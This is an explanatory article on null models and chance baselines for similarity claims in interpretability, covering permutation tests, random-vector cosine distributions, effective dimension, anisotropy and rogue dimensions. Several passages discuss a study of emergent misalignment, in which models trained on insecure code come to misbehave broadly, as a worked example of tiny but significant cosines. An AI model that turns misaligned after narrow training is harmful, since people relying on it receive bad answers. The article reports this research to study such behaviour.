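# Null models and chance baselines for similarity claims in interpretability research

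## Similarity claims and what a null model is

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks. Much of its evidence consists of similarity scores. A researcher finds a vector inside a language model, computes how closely it matches another vector, and takes a high score as a sign of a real connection, such as one mechanism being reused for two tasks or two models categorizing the world in the same way. The score means little until one knows how high it would have been without that connection. To find out, researchers use a null model, a procedure that generates data without the claimed structure while keeping specified other properties of the real data. The score computed on the generated data is the chance baseline.

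Earlier work also criticised interpretability for neglecting this step. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Morcos and Leavitt (2020) objected that the field often worked without concrete null hypotheses and relied on intuitions from two or three dimensions that fail in thousands. Their example is the bell curve. In one dimension most of its mass lies near the centre, but in many dimensions most of it lies in a thin shell at a constant distance from the centre.

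### Vectors, directions and cosines

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then computes a new vector from the previous ones, and these intermediate vectors are the model's activations. The final step uses the unembedding, a matrix that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the final activation, and the model is more likely to output tokens with higher scores next.

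Researchers look in these spaces for directions, vectors that they take to represent a concept or feature. One simple method is to average the activations on French sentences, subtract the average on English sentences, and treat the difference as a "French" direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes the view behind such methods, in which an activation is a weighted sum h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where each f is the value of a feature (such as "is written in French") on the current input and each w is that feature's direction. A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. If a network represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, so nonzero similarity between two of them need not mean that the concepts are related.

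The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For example, a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3) have dot product 3·4 + 4·3 = 24 and both have length 5, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The vector (4, −3) is perpendicular to a and has cosine 0 with it, while (−3, −4) points opposite to a and has cosine −1. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so (6, 8), which is twice a, has cosine 1 with a.

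A cosine of 0.96 between a and b means the angle between them is about 16 degrees. An arrow that points in a random direction in the plane lands within 16 degrees of a, on either side, about 9% of the time. This 9% is a chance baseline from the simplest null model, the isotropic null, under which every direction is equally likely. In two dimensions, then, a cosine of 0.96 would be only mildly surprising.

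### Four kinds of claim

Some papers compare one direction with another. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies models that misbehave broadly after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. It links this change to persona directions the models already had, and tests its cosine similarities against those of random directions.

Others compare a direction with vocabulary words. The logit lens applies the unembedding to an activation from a middle layer and reads off the top-scoring tokens. Wendler and colleagues used it in 2024 to argue that Llama-2 routes text in other languages through English-like representations. Later work disputed both the technique and the conclusion, as Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann recount in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026).

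A claim can also compare one model's whole representation with another's. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks represent data increasingly alike as they scale, even when one network handles images and the other text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) retested it in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The scores used for such claims measure whether inputs that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. Plain cosines between the two models' vectors do not work, because the models have different axes and often different numbers of them.

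Finally, some claims match a learned feature with a human concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Researchers commonly label each dictionary entry by reading the texts on which it is most active. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examines whether such a label also describes the effect of turning the feature up or down.

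### What a null model keeps and what it destroys

Building a null model means choosing which properties of the real data to preserve and which to randomise. Váša and Mišić (2022), in *Null models in network neuroscience*, describe this choice for maps of brain wiring. They arrange null models on a spectrum from liberal ones, which preserve few properties, to conservative ones, which preserve many. When a score beats a more conservative null model, fewer uninteresting explanations for it remain.

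The activations of two networks on the same inputs can be written as two tables, each with one row per input. A common null model shuffles the rows of one table. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) does this 1,000 times and recomputes the similarity each time. Each table keeps the same vectors, with the same lengths and spread, but the rows of the two tables no longer correspond. Other null models keep the architecture and randomise the network's weights, or keep the mean and covariance of the real vectors and randomise everything else.

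Null models differ in what they keep, so a score can easily beat one and fail against another. Shi and colleagues looked for a common pattern among the sentences that most strongly activate a single coordinate of a language model, and found one in 80% of such sets. They found one in 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences, but in 82% of sets of sentences that most strongly activate a *random direction*. The random-sentence null keeps the corpus but discards all selection by activation, while the random-direction null keeps that selection and discards only the special status of the coordinate, which was the point at issue. Sentences far out along almost any direction in the activation space have something in common, so the 80% figure does not support the idea that a given coordinate stands for a given concept.

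### A permutation test on six sentences

Shuffling is the basis of a general procedure called the permutation test. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) traces the test to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1935. A made-up example small enough to do by hand shows all parts of the test.

A researcher has a candidate "French" direction and computes its cosine similarity with the activations of six new sentences. The three French sentences score 0.62, 0.55 and 0.31. The three English ones score 0.38, 0.12 and 0.05. The French average is 0.49 and the English average is 0.18, a difference of 0.31.

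If the direction had nothing to do with language, the labels "French" and "English" would be arbitrary tags on six numbers. There are 20 ways to give three of six sentences the French tag: the real one and 19 others. Of those 19, only one gives a difference at least as large, namely the one that tags 0.62, 0.55 and 0.38 as French, for a difference of 0.36. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as the observed one) / (K + 1),

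where K is the number of shuffles. Here that is (1 + 1)/(19 + 1) = 0.10. If the null hypothesis is true, a difference this large or larger arises one time in ten.

The p-value is (b + 1)/(K + 1), where K is the number of other arrangements scored and b is the number of those that match or exceed the observed score. The added ones count the real arrangement, which is also a possible arrangement. Under the null hypothesis, the observed score is equally likely to hold any rank among the K + 1 scores, so the chance that at most b of the others match or exceed it is (b + 1)/(K + 1). Larger datasets have too many arrangements to list, so researchers draw K of them at random; *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) draws 2,000 and uses the same formula. Reporting b/K instead can give p-values of exactly zero. In Phipson and Smyth's genetics example, with 30,000 genes and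 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of zero even if no gene has any effect. No later correction can remove these false positives, because multiplying a p-value of zero by any number still gives zero.

The test does not assume normally distributed data, but it does assume exchangeability, meaning that shuffling leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged when the null hypothesis is true. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) describes a case where this fails, a study that tests for a difference between men and women while controlling for age. Even if sex has no effect, age may have one, so measurements from older and younger participants are not exchangeable. Text data can violate the assumption too. If the six sentences came from only two documents, they would be closer to two independent observations than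 six, and the figure of 0.10 would be too optimistic.

Winkler and colleagues address this by shuffling only within blocks of interchangeable observations. Suppose the six sentences are three translation pairs, with cosines (0.62, 0.38), (0.55, 0.12) and (0.31, 0.05), French first. Language labels can swap only within a pair, which leaves 2³ = 8 arrangements. The French sentence scores higher in every pair, so no other arrangement matches the observed difference, and p = 1/8 = 0.125. This is the smallest p-value possible with three pairs, so the restricted test, though fairer, needs more sentences than an unrestricted shuffle to reach a low p-value.

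Holmström and colleagues used both kinds of shuffle in a study of 21 language models from five families. They measured how far each model shares representations across languages, then tested whether models with more sharing are better at transfer, meaning that they learn a task in English and perform it in other languages. One sharing score, average neuron-wise correlation (ANC), checks whether each neuron responds similarly to a sentence and its translation. When they shuffled transfer results across all 21 models, ANC's link with transfer had p = 0.0001. When they shuffled only within families, p rose to 0.405. The link came from differences between families, which also differ in architecture and training data. The within-family test is weak because each family has few models, but it can still detect some links. Another score, interlingual local overlap (ILO), counts how often a token's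 nearest neighbours come from other languages. Its link with transfer was significant under both shuffles, with p = 0.0001 across all models and p = 0.014 within families.

### P-values and effect sizes

A p-value measures how often the null model reaches the observed score, not how similar two things are. The effect size is a separate number, which in the French example is the difference of 0.31. With sixty sentences and the same spread of cosines, the difference would still be 0.31, but almost surely none of 10,000 random shuffles would match it, and p would fall from 0.10 to about 0.0001. The direction would match French no better than before, but there would be stronger evidence that it matches at all.

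The textbook p-value for a correlation between two maps of the cortex depends on how many units the cortex is divided into, a problem that *Regional patterns of human cortex development correlate with underlying neurobiology* encounters in brain imaging. That number is rather arbitrary, since a researcher can divide the same cortex into a few regions or thousands of small units, and the correlation means the same thing either way. In interpretability, the number of inputs is just as arbitrary and usually easy to increase. With enough inputs, almost any faint association becomes significant, so a paper that reports only p < 0.001 omits the size of the association, which is more informative.

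A tiny p-value also doesn't show where an association comes from. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* compares how different image-processing networks arrange the same words, and shuffles labels only among words of equal length so that length cannot explain a match. Every observed score was higher than every shuffled score, even in comparisons that involved an untrained network.

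### The dead salmon

So far each example has involved one test. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) shows what happens with thousands. The researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling. The scanner divides its field of view into small cubes called voxels, and the analysis tested each voxel separately for a change in signal between photographs and rest. At p < 0.001, a common threshold at the time, 16 of 8,064 voxels passed, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

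Noise alone accounts for this. A test at 0.001 gives a false positive about once in a thousand tries, so 8,064 tests should yield about eight. Neighbouring voxels also tend to rise and fall together, so false positives form clusters that look like anatomy. Bennett and colleagues then applied two standard corrections. One controls the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests. The other controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. No voxel remained significant under either correction, even with the permitted rate relaxed to 25%. In a longer journal version, they found that 193 of 260 brain-imaging papers in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had applied any such correction.

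The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 8,064 tests and an overall error rate of 5%, the new threshold is about 0.000006. A permutation p-value can't fall below 1/(K + 1), so each test would need more than 161,000 shuffles to be able to pass. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* uses a method that needs fewer shuffles. It compares the largest score over all features with the largest score from each shuffle, so that the null model goes through the same selection as the real data.

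Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that false findings are a worse problem in interpretability than they were in neuroscience. Correcting for the number of tests was enough to remove the apparent brain activity in a scan of a dead salmon. In a neural network, they argue, several incompatible explanations can fit the same activations equally well, and no correction picks out the right one. They therefore treat a comparison with a null model as a very low bar, but a similarity claim still has to clear it. In practice, dimension, uneven spread and search all raise that bar.

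Dimension determines how large the cosine between unrelated directions tends to be, so the 9% figure for the plane changes drastically in several thousand dimensions. Dimension also affects scores that compare whole representations, some of which rise with the width of the models even when the data are pure noise. Uneven spread matters because the isotropic null assumes that activations are spread evenly in all directions, and real activations are not. In six models for which Holmström and colleagues give figures, the average cosine between randomly paired activations ranged from 0.86 to 0.99, so a cosine of 0.85 between two activations in any of them would be below average. Search raises the same problem as the salmon example, because the best match from comparing a direction with every token in a vocabulary, or every layer of one model with every layer of another, will look good even in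 noise.

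## How similar random directions are

In two dimensions, a random vector has a cosine of at least 0.3 with a given vector about 40% of the time. In 4,096 dimensions, a common width for a language model's vectors, this practically never happens under the isotropic null. Papers that compare a cosine with chance most often use the distribution of cosines under this null as their baseline.

### Evenly spread vectors

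The cosine similarity between two independent random vectors in d dimensions, each equally likely to point in any direction, has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. The standard deviation is 0.1 for d = 100, 0.036 for d = 768 and 0.016 for d = 4,096. Rotating the whole space does not change the angle between the vectors, so we can assume the first lies along the first axis. If the second has length 1, the cosine is its first coordinate. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the mean is 0. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so that average is 1/d, which is the variance of the cosine. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) derives the same mean and variance as a reference for its own cosines. The result also holds if only one vector is random and the other is any fixed vector.

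The full distribution has the density

f(z) = Γ(d/2) / (√π · Γ((d−1)/2)) · (1 − z²)^((d−3)/2), for z between −1 and 1.

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The terms that contain it only make the total probability equal 1, and the last factor sets the shape. This is a Beta distribution stretched to run from −1 to 1. In two dimensions the exponent is −1/2, and cosines concentrate near −1 and 1. In three dimensions the exponent is 0, and every cosine is equally likely. From four dimensions on, the density peaks at 0, and the peak narrows as d grows. In *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) give the equivalent law for the angle θ, whose density is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2). They find it very close to a bell curve from about five dimensions. In 768 dimensions, more than 99% of random pairs are within about six degrees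 of a right angle.

Real embeddings can match this prediction if their coordinates are standardized first. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) transformed 300-dimensional word vectors so that each coordinate had mean 0 and variance 1, then computed the cosines of 10,000 random pairs. One divided by the variance of those cosines was 309.7, close to the predicted 300.

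### Uneven spread and effective dimension

Without such a transformation, the vectors vary far more along some directions than others. Suppose they have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The eigenvalues of Σ are the variances along d perpendicular axes. The trace tr(Σ) is the sum of these variances, and tr(Σ²) is the sum of their squares.

Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, work out what this does to the cosine. The squared dot product of two independent vectors averages tr(Σ²), because each axis contributes its variance squared and the cross terms cancel. The squared length of each vector averages tr(Σ). If all the vectors have the same length, dividing by the two lengths gives

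Var(cos) = tr(Σ²) / tr(Σ)² = 1 / d_eff, where d_eff = tr(Σ)² / tr(Σ²).

The number d_eff is the effective dimension, which *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) calls the participation ratio. It equals d when all axes have the same variance and 1 when a single axis has all of it.

If vectors with 4,096 coordinates use all directions equally, the cosine between unrelated pairs has a standard deviation of 0.016. If their effective dimension is 50, the standard deviation is 0.14, and a cosine of 0.3 is about 2 standard deviations from zero instead of about 19. When the vectors use 50 directions equally, about 3% of unrelated pairs have a cosine at least this far from zero.

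A little unevenness in the variance across axes can greatly reduce the effective dimension. If one axis has 14% of the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally, the effective dimension is about 50. The formula squares each axis's share, so the large axis contributes 0.14² ≈ 0.02 to the variance of the cosine, while the others together contribute about 0.0002.

When lengths vary, the formula is generally only approximate. Gröger and colleagues prove that its error is at most 2κ + κ² + κ⁴, where κ is the standard deviation of the squared length divided by its mean. This bound is very loose. For isotropic Gaussian vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the formula is exact, but the bound is more than 180 times the variance. Measuring the spread directly is safer unless the lengths are almost constant.

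The input embeddings of three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had measured effective dimensions of 1,430 (Vicuna), 1,713 (LLaMA 3.1) and 830 (Qwen 2.5). Vicuna and LLaMA 3.1 embeddings have 4,096 coordinates, and Qwen 2.5 embeddings have 3,584. The formula predicts standard deviations of 0.024 to 0.035, and the measured ones were 0.02 to 0.03. The effective dimensions are probably underestimates because each comes from a sample of 5,000 vectors. A sample that size from an isotropic distribution in 4,096 dimensions would give an estimate of only about 2,250.

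Image models were much more uneven. SigLIP and CLIP cut an image into patches and compute a vector for each. SigLIP's patch vectors had an effective dimension of 51 out of 1,152, much like the worked example. CLIP's had an effective dimension of 4.5 out of 1,024. For CLIP, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.47, about twice the measured 0.23, while the isotropic prediction of 0.03 is too low by a factor of more than seven.

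### Measured cosines of real embeddings

Effective dimension describes the spread of chance cosines around zero, but real embeddings seldom have a mean cosine of zero. In *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (2025), Luisto computed the cosine of every pair of input embeddings in 13 language models. Five of them show the range:

| Model | Dimensions | Isotropic standard deviation | Measured mean | Measured standard deviation |
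|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa base | 768 | 0.036 | 0.023 | 0.054 |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.036 | 0.270 | 0.054 |
| BERT base uncased | 768 | 0.036 | 0.442 | 0.098 |
| T5 large | 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.116 | 0.047 |
| BERT large uncased | 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.299 | 0.100 |

The isotropic prediction for the mean is 0 in every row. Across all 13 models, the measured standard deviation was 1.3 to 3.2 times the isotropic one. The mean was always positive because the vectors share a common offset, which usually matters more than the extra spread. In GPT-2, a cosine of 0.3 is more than eight isotropic standard deviations above zero, yet about a quarter of all token pairs exceed it. In 10 of the 13 models, the median pair is more than three isotropic standard deviations above zero.

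These models are all fairly small and old, and input embeddings are only one kind of vector. Still, no cosine threshold that depends only on d can be right for both RoBERTa base and BERT base uncased. They have the same number of dimensions, but a cosine of 0.3 is far above average in RoBERTa and below average in BERT.

### Near-orthogonality is the default

Finding two nearly perpendicular directions in a model is unsurprising if almost all pairs of unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless takes low cosines between directions to confirm "structural independence". The study trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations, for six properties that it groups under metacognition. It then compared the probes' weight vectors in five models. The largest absolute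 cosine was 0.25, and the mean was below 0.06 in every model.

Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would have passed this test more easily, since their absolute cosines average about 0.012. A cosine of 0.25 would be 16 standard deviations from zero if directions were isotropic, so by that standard at least one pair of probes is strikingly similar. The isotropic standard is suspect for trained probes, so this doesn't establish a relation between the properties, but it does remove the argument for independence.

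The same paper has evidence against this from directions estimated by subtracting average activations instead of training probes. One shared component explained 68 to 97% of the variance among those differences. The paper attributes this component to a general signal that the prompt has been modified, and argues that the probes isolate what is specific to each property. That may be right, but noise also pushes cosines towards zero. If independent noise makes up 90% of the squared length of each of two estimated directions, their cosine will be about 0.1 even when both estimate the same direction. One remedy is to train each probe twice, on separate halves of the data. The cosine between the two copies then shows how high a cosine between different probes could have been.

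### The three-sigma rule

The opposite mistake is to treat every cosine clearly different from zero as meaningful. *Navigational Thinking as an Emerging Paradigm of Computer Science* (2026) states that in 768 dimensions "any deviation from orthogonality becomes a strong signal". A common version of this idea counts a cosine as meaningful if it is more than three isotropic standard deviations from zero, which happens for about 0.3% of pairs of random isotropic vectors.

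*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses this three-sigma threshold to study retrievers, models that turn queries and passages into vectors and rank passages by their dot product with the query. Retrievers trained on human relevance labels tend to rank passages written by language models above human passages with the same meaning. To find out why, the researchers computed two average differences in embedding space, one from human passages to their machine-written counterparts and one from irrelevant passages to relevant ones. In most datasets, the cosine between the two exceeded 0.108, which is three sigma for random directions in 768 dimensions.

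The paper's appendix calls this three-sigma threshold a "significance criterion", but the main text uses it only as a descriptive reference and warns that retriever embeddings may not be isotropic. One of the paper's examples shows how poorly the threshold fits. In a dataset of Wikipedia passages, the shift from human to machine text has an average cosine of 0.15 with the dataset's overall direction, but for one passage the cosine is −0.22, six sigma below zero. This is probably because individual shifts vary far more than isotropic vectors do, yet the three-sigma rule would count the passage as strong evidence for the reverse effect.

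Huang and colleagues therefore added a better null model. They reversed each human-to-machine shift with probability one half, recomputed the cosines, and repeated this 1,000 times. The flips remove any consistent orientation from human to machine text but preserve each shift's length and axis, so the null data are as uneven as the real data. For the retriever they tested, the alignment with the relevance direction had p = 0.001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 repetitions. This is much stronger evidence than the three-sigma rule gives. The test doesn't show whether the alignment is specific to machine-written text, since other systematic differences, such as formal versus casual wording, might align with relevance just as well.

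A null model that is more isotropic than the data can also produce false effects in statistics other than cosine similarity. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) found that such a model produced a spurious excess of 2.4 to 5.1 standard deviations in one geometric statistic, on vectors with uneven spread and no other structure.

### Significance and size

A cosine can be statistically significant against a suitable null model and still be tiny. The square of a cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. By this measure, a cosine of 0.1 means that one vector explains 1% of the other, although Luisto describes it as 10%. In 4,096 dimensions, the three-sigma threshold is a cosine of 0.047, which corresponds to a share of about 0.2%.

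The more dimensions there are, the smaller a cosine can be and still be statistically significant. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides an extreme example, because it compares directions in the space of a model's roughly ten billion trained parameters. For each of 195 test prompts, the study computed the gradient, which is the direction that most increases the model's preference for a misaligned answer over an aligned one. It then took the cosine between this gradient and the first step of training on a given dataset. That step changes every parameter by the same amount, up or down, so its direction is a list of plus and minus signs.

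The cosine between a random sign vector and any fixed gradient over P parameters has mean 0 and standard deviation P^(−1/2), which is about 10⁻⁵ here. The study checked this with one random sign vector and 195 prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was 8.6 × 10⁻⁶, as predicted. The mean was 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, with a 95% interval from 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.1 × 10⁻⁶, which excludes zero even though the vector contains no information about misalignment.

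This is probably because the 195 gradients resemble one another. A random vector that happens to point slightly towards their common component will have a slightly positive cosine with most of them. The interval measures how precisely the prompts determine the mean *for that vector*, and a different random vector could easily have given a negative mean. To test whether a direction differs from random ones, a study needs many random directions, because adding prompts only narrows the interval around the mean for a single random vector.

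First steps on real text had cosines of 0.018 to 0.032 with the gradients, 2,000 to 4,000 null standard deviations from zero. These cosines are almost no evidence about misalignment, because any direction computed from real text beats the random baseline by a huge margin. Insecure code, the training data known to cause broad misbehaviour, scored 0.019, below harmless chat at 0.024. The highest score, 0.032, came from insecure code whose answers had been shuffled among the prompts. The study therefore bases its claim on a narrower comparison, between insecure code and the same code presented as educational material. The insecure version scored 0.0014 higher. The difference was positive in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, with a p-value of 0.0001, the smallest its permutation test could give. The effect is well established but small, about 7% of the level that both datasets share.

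Dividing a difference by its standard deviation does not solve this because, according to the study, a gap of a few percent can produce a standardised effect of eight or nine when the statistic barely varies. A small cosine can still matter because cosines discard length. The dot products behind these cosines, which keep the length of each gradient, correlated at about 0.8 with how far each group of prompts moved during later training. They predicted this movement almost as well for the educational code as for the insecure code.

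## Anisotropy and rogue dimensions

Anisotropy is an uneven spread of vectors, such as the shared offset behind the positive mean cosines above. Researchers often measure it as the mean cosine of randomly chosen pairs. In transformers, much of this mean can come from a few coordinates with unusually large magnitudes, called rogue dimensions.

### A shared mean

Write each vector as x = μ + z, where μ is the mean of all the vectors and z is the part that varies, with mean zero and covariance Σ. For two independent vectors, the varying parts cancel on average, so the expected dot product is ‖μ‖². The expected squared length of each vector is ‖μ‖² + tr(Σ). If lengths do not vary much,

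mean cosine ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + tr(Σ)).

Suppose the vectors have 768 coordinates, one of which always equals 28, while the others are independent standard normal numbers. Then ‖μ‖² = 28² = 784 and tr(Σ) = 767, so the mean cosine is 784/1,551, or about 0.51. The standard deviation is only 0.02, so almost every pair has a cosine between 0.45 and 0.57. These vectors share only a constant, but under the isotropic null, a cosine of 0.5 in 768 dimensions would be 14 standard deviations from zero.

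Averaging strengthens the effect. Researchers often compare activations averaged over the words of a sentence or over many sentences about one topic. An average of n independent vectors has the same mean μ as the individual vectors but only 1/n of the variance. In the example, averaging ten vectors at a time raises the mean cosine from 0.51 to 0.91.

A large coordinate causes a different problem if it varies. Suppose it equals 28 in half of the vectors and −28 in the other half. The mean cosine is then zero, but every cosine is close to 0.5 if the two signs match and close to −0.5 if they don't. The coordinate now almost entirely determines the ranking of pairs, whereas the constant one raised all cosines by a similar amount and left the ranking mostly intact.

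### The mean cosine of random words

Anisotropy is usually defined as the average cosine between the vectors of randomly drawn word occurrences. The definition comes from Ethayarajh (2019). *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* measured this average in each layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, early language models that give a word a different vector in each context. The average was clearly above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer, which ignores context. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then rose to almost 1 in the last layer.

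Ethayarajh also proposed correcting other similarity scores in the same layer by subtracting this average. A cosine of 0.95 between two uses of a word is high if random words have a mean cosine of 0, but below chance if their mean is 0.99.

Subtracting the baseline sets chance similarity to zero but does not widen the range of scores above it. With a baseline of 0.99, no corrected score can exceed 0.01. Ethayarajh found almost no corrected similarity between different uses of the same word in GPT-2's last layer, and concluded that the vectors depend almost entirely on context. But the baseline in that layer was so close to 1 that the corrected score had to be near zero whether or not this was true.

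### Splitting the cosine by coordinate

A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖).

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) averaged each coordinate's contribution to cosine similarity over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They did this for every layer of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, whose representations all have 768 coordinates. If every coordinate contributed equally, each would supply 0.13% of the mean cosine.

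They also tested whether the coordinates that contribute most determine which pairs look similar. They removed those coordinates, recomputed the cosines, and correlated the new values with the old ones. The squared correlation, r², is the share of variation in the original cosines that the remaining coordinates explain. The table shows results for the most anisotropic layer of each model.

| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from largest coordinate | r² without top 1 | r² without top 3 |
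|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The paper's values for removing three coordinates and for removing five are identical to three decimals in every layer of all four models. This is probably a reporting error, so the last column may actually show the results of removing five.

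GPT-2's largest coordinate is much like the constant 28 in the example. It supplies most of the mean cosine, but removing it changes the ranking of pairs little. BERT's largest coordinate is more like the one that flips sign, since removing it leaves almost nothing of the original pattern. Word2Vec and GloVe, older models with one fixed vector per word, have no such coordinates. Their mean cosines were 0.10 to 0.13, and r² stayed at 0.93 or above even with the top five coordinates removed.

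Removing five coordinates brought the mean cosine down to 0.25 or less in every layer of the four transformers. Different uses of the same word were then clearly more similar than random words in all layers, including the last layer of GPT-2.

The rogue dimensions often respond to full stops or to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, two tokens in first position have a mean cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. Timkey and van Schijndel tested how much the models use these coordinates by setting each coordinate to zero in turn and measuring the change in the model's predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine had almost no effect. The mismatch was smaller in BERT, and zeroing a rogue dimension often mattered more than zeroing an ordinary one. Rogue dimensions can therefore be useful to the model,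 but their share of the cosine is far out of proportion to their effect on its predictions.

Even within one layer, the baseline depends on how one samples the pairs. For GPT-2's input layer, Timkey and van Schijndel measured a mean cosine of 0.48 on running text, while Luisto found 0.27 when each token in the vocabulary counted once. Common tokens make up most of running text, which may explain part of the gap. Across 2,710 pairs of word uses with the same meaning, *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) found that the cosine fell by about 0.01 with each doubling of word frequency. At that rate, a word a thousand times as common as another would score about 0.1 lower, so a fair baseline needs random pairs of similar frequency.

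### What the corrections assume

Timkey and van Schijndel compared four corrections by how well the corrected similarities matched human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. They represented each word by its average vector over 200 to 500 sentences. Researchers had previously found that agreement with such ratings almost vanished in the final layers, and had concluded that those layers no longer represent general word meaning. After standardising, similarities from the later layers matched the ratings about as well as those from the middle layers, or better, so the later layers still contained the information, but a few coordinates had obscured it in the cosine similarities.

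Centring subtracts the mean vector, on the assumption that whatever all vectors share is irrelevant. In the worked example it lowers the mean cosine from 0.51 to 0. It does not shrink a coordinate that varies widely, and in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet it brought no substantial gain. The result also depends on which data the mean comes from. Subtracting the mean of a French corpus from French activations removes whatever marks them as French. Centring a small set of vectors on its own mean biases cosines downward, because k vectors of equal length that sum to zero have an average pairwise cosine of −1/(k − 1), which is −0.2 for six concept vectors.

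Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. This was the most successful correction, with better agreement than plain cosine everywhere except the early layers of BERT. It treats differences in scale between coordinates as meaningless, so a nearly constant coordinate full of noise counts as much as any other. It also does not correct an oversized direction that is spread across many coordinates. Whitening does, because it also removes correlations between coordinates.

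A third method, all-but-the-top, centres the vectors and then deletes the few directions along which they vary most. The original recommendation was to delete one direction per hundred coordinates, or about seven for these models, but this left poor agreement in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Deleting only one direction worked better for RoBERTa, and no number helped much for GPT-2. The method also assumes that the strongest directions are noise. In a mixture of French and English text, the strongest direction may well be the language, and a researcher who deletes it can no longer find a "French" direction.

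Rank-based similarity replaces the entries of each vector with their ranks within that vector and computes a correlation. It needs no reference corpus. In the worked example, the coordinate at 28 has the highest rank in both vectors and adds about 0.004 to the correlation, while it added 0.5 to the cosine. Ranking helped in every layer, though often less than standardising did. Ranking doesn't remove an offset spread thinly over many coordinates, because the same coordinates tend to rank high in every vector.

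A perfectly even spread of vectors (isotropy) is not a sensible goal in itself. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that isotropy is incompatible with clusters in the data and works against linear classification. Vectors that form separate groups by topic, for example, are not isotropic. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* found that making vectors less isotropic during training improved performance on most of the tasks and models it tested.

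The paper also rejects the mean cosine as a measure of isotropy, as does *IsoScore*, by Rudman, Gillman and colleagues. For example, the coordinate that flips between 28 and −28 holds about half of the total variance, yet the mean cosine is zero.

### Nineteen text encoders

How much these problems matter depends on the model. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared nineteen encoders, which are models that turn a sentence into a single vector. Some were language models used without further training, and others were trained further to make cosine reflect meaning. For each encoder, Parupudi computed nineteen similarity measures on seven datasets of labelled sentence pairs and correlated the scores with the labels.

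The result depended on the share of total variance in the single most variable coordinate, which Parupudi calls rogue-dimension dominance. It was above 1% in nine encoders, where cosine had an average correlation of 0.324 with the labels and the best alternative measure added 0.055. In the other ten, cosine reached 0.602 and the alternatives added only 0.001. The measures that beat cosine used ranks or absolute differences, which limit the influence of one large coordinate. Across all nineteen encoders, dominance had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the size of the gain over cosine. The linear correlation was 0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case with 41% of its variance in one coordinate.

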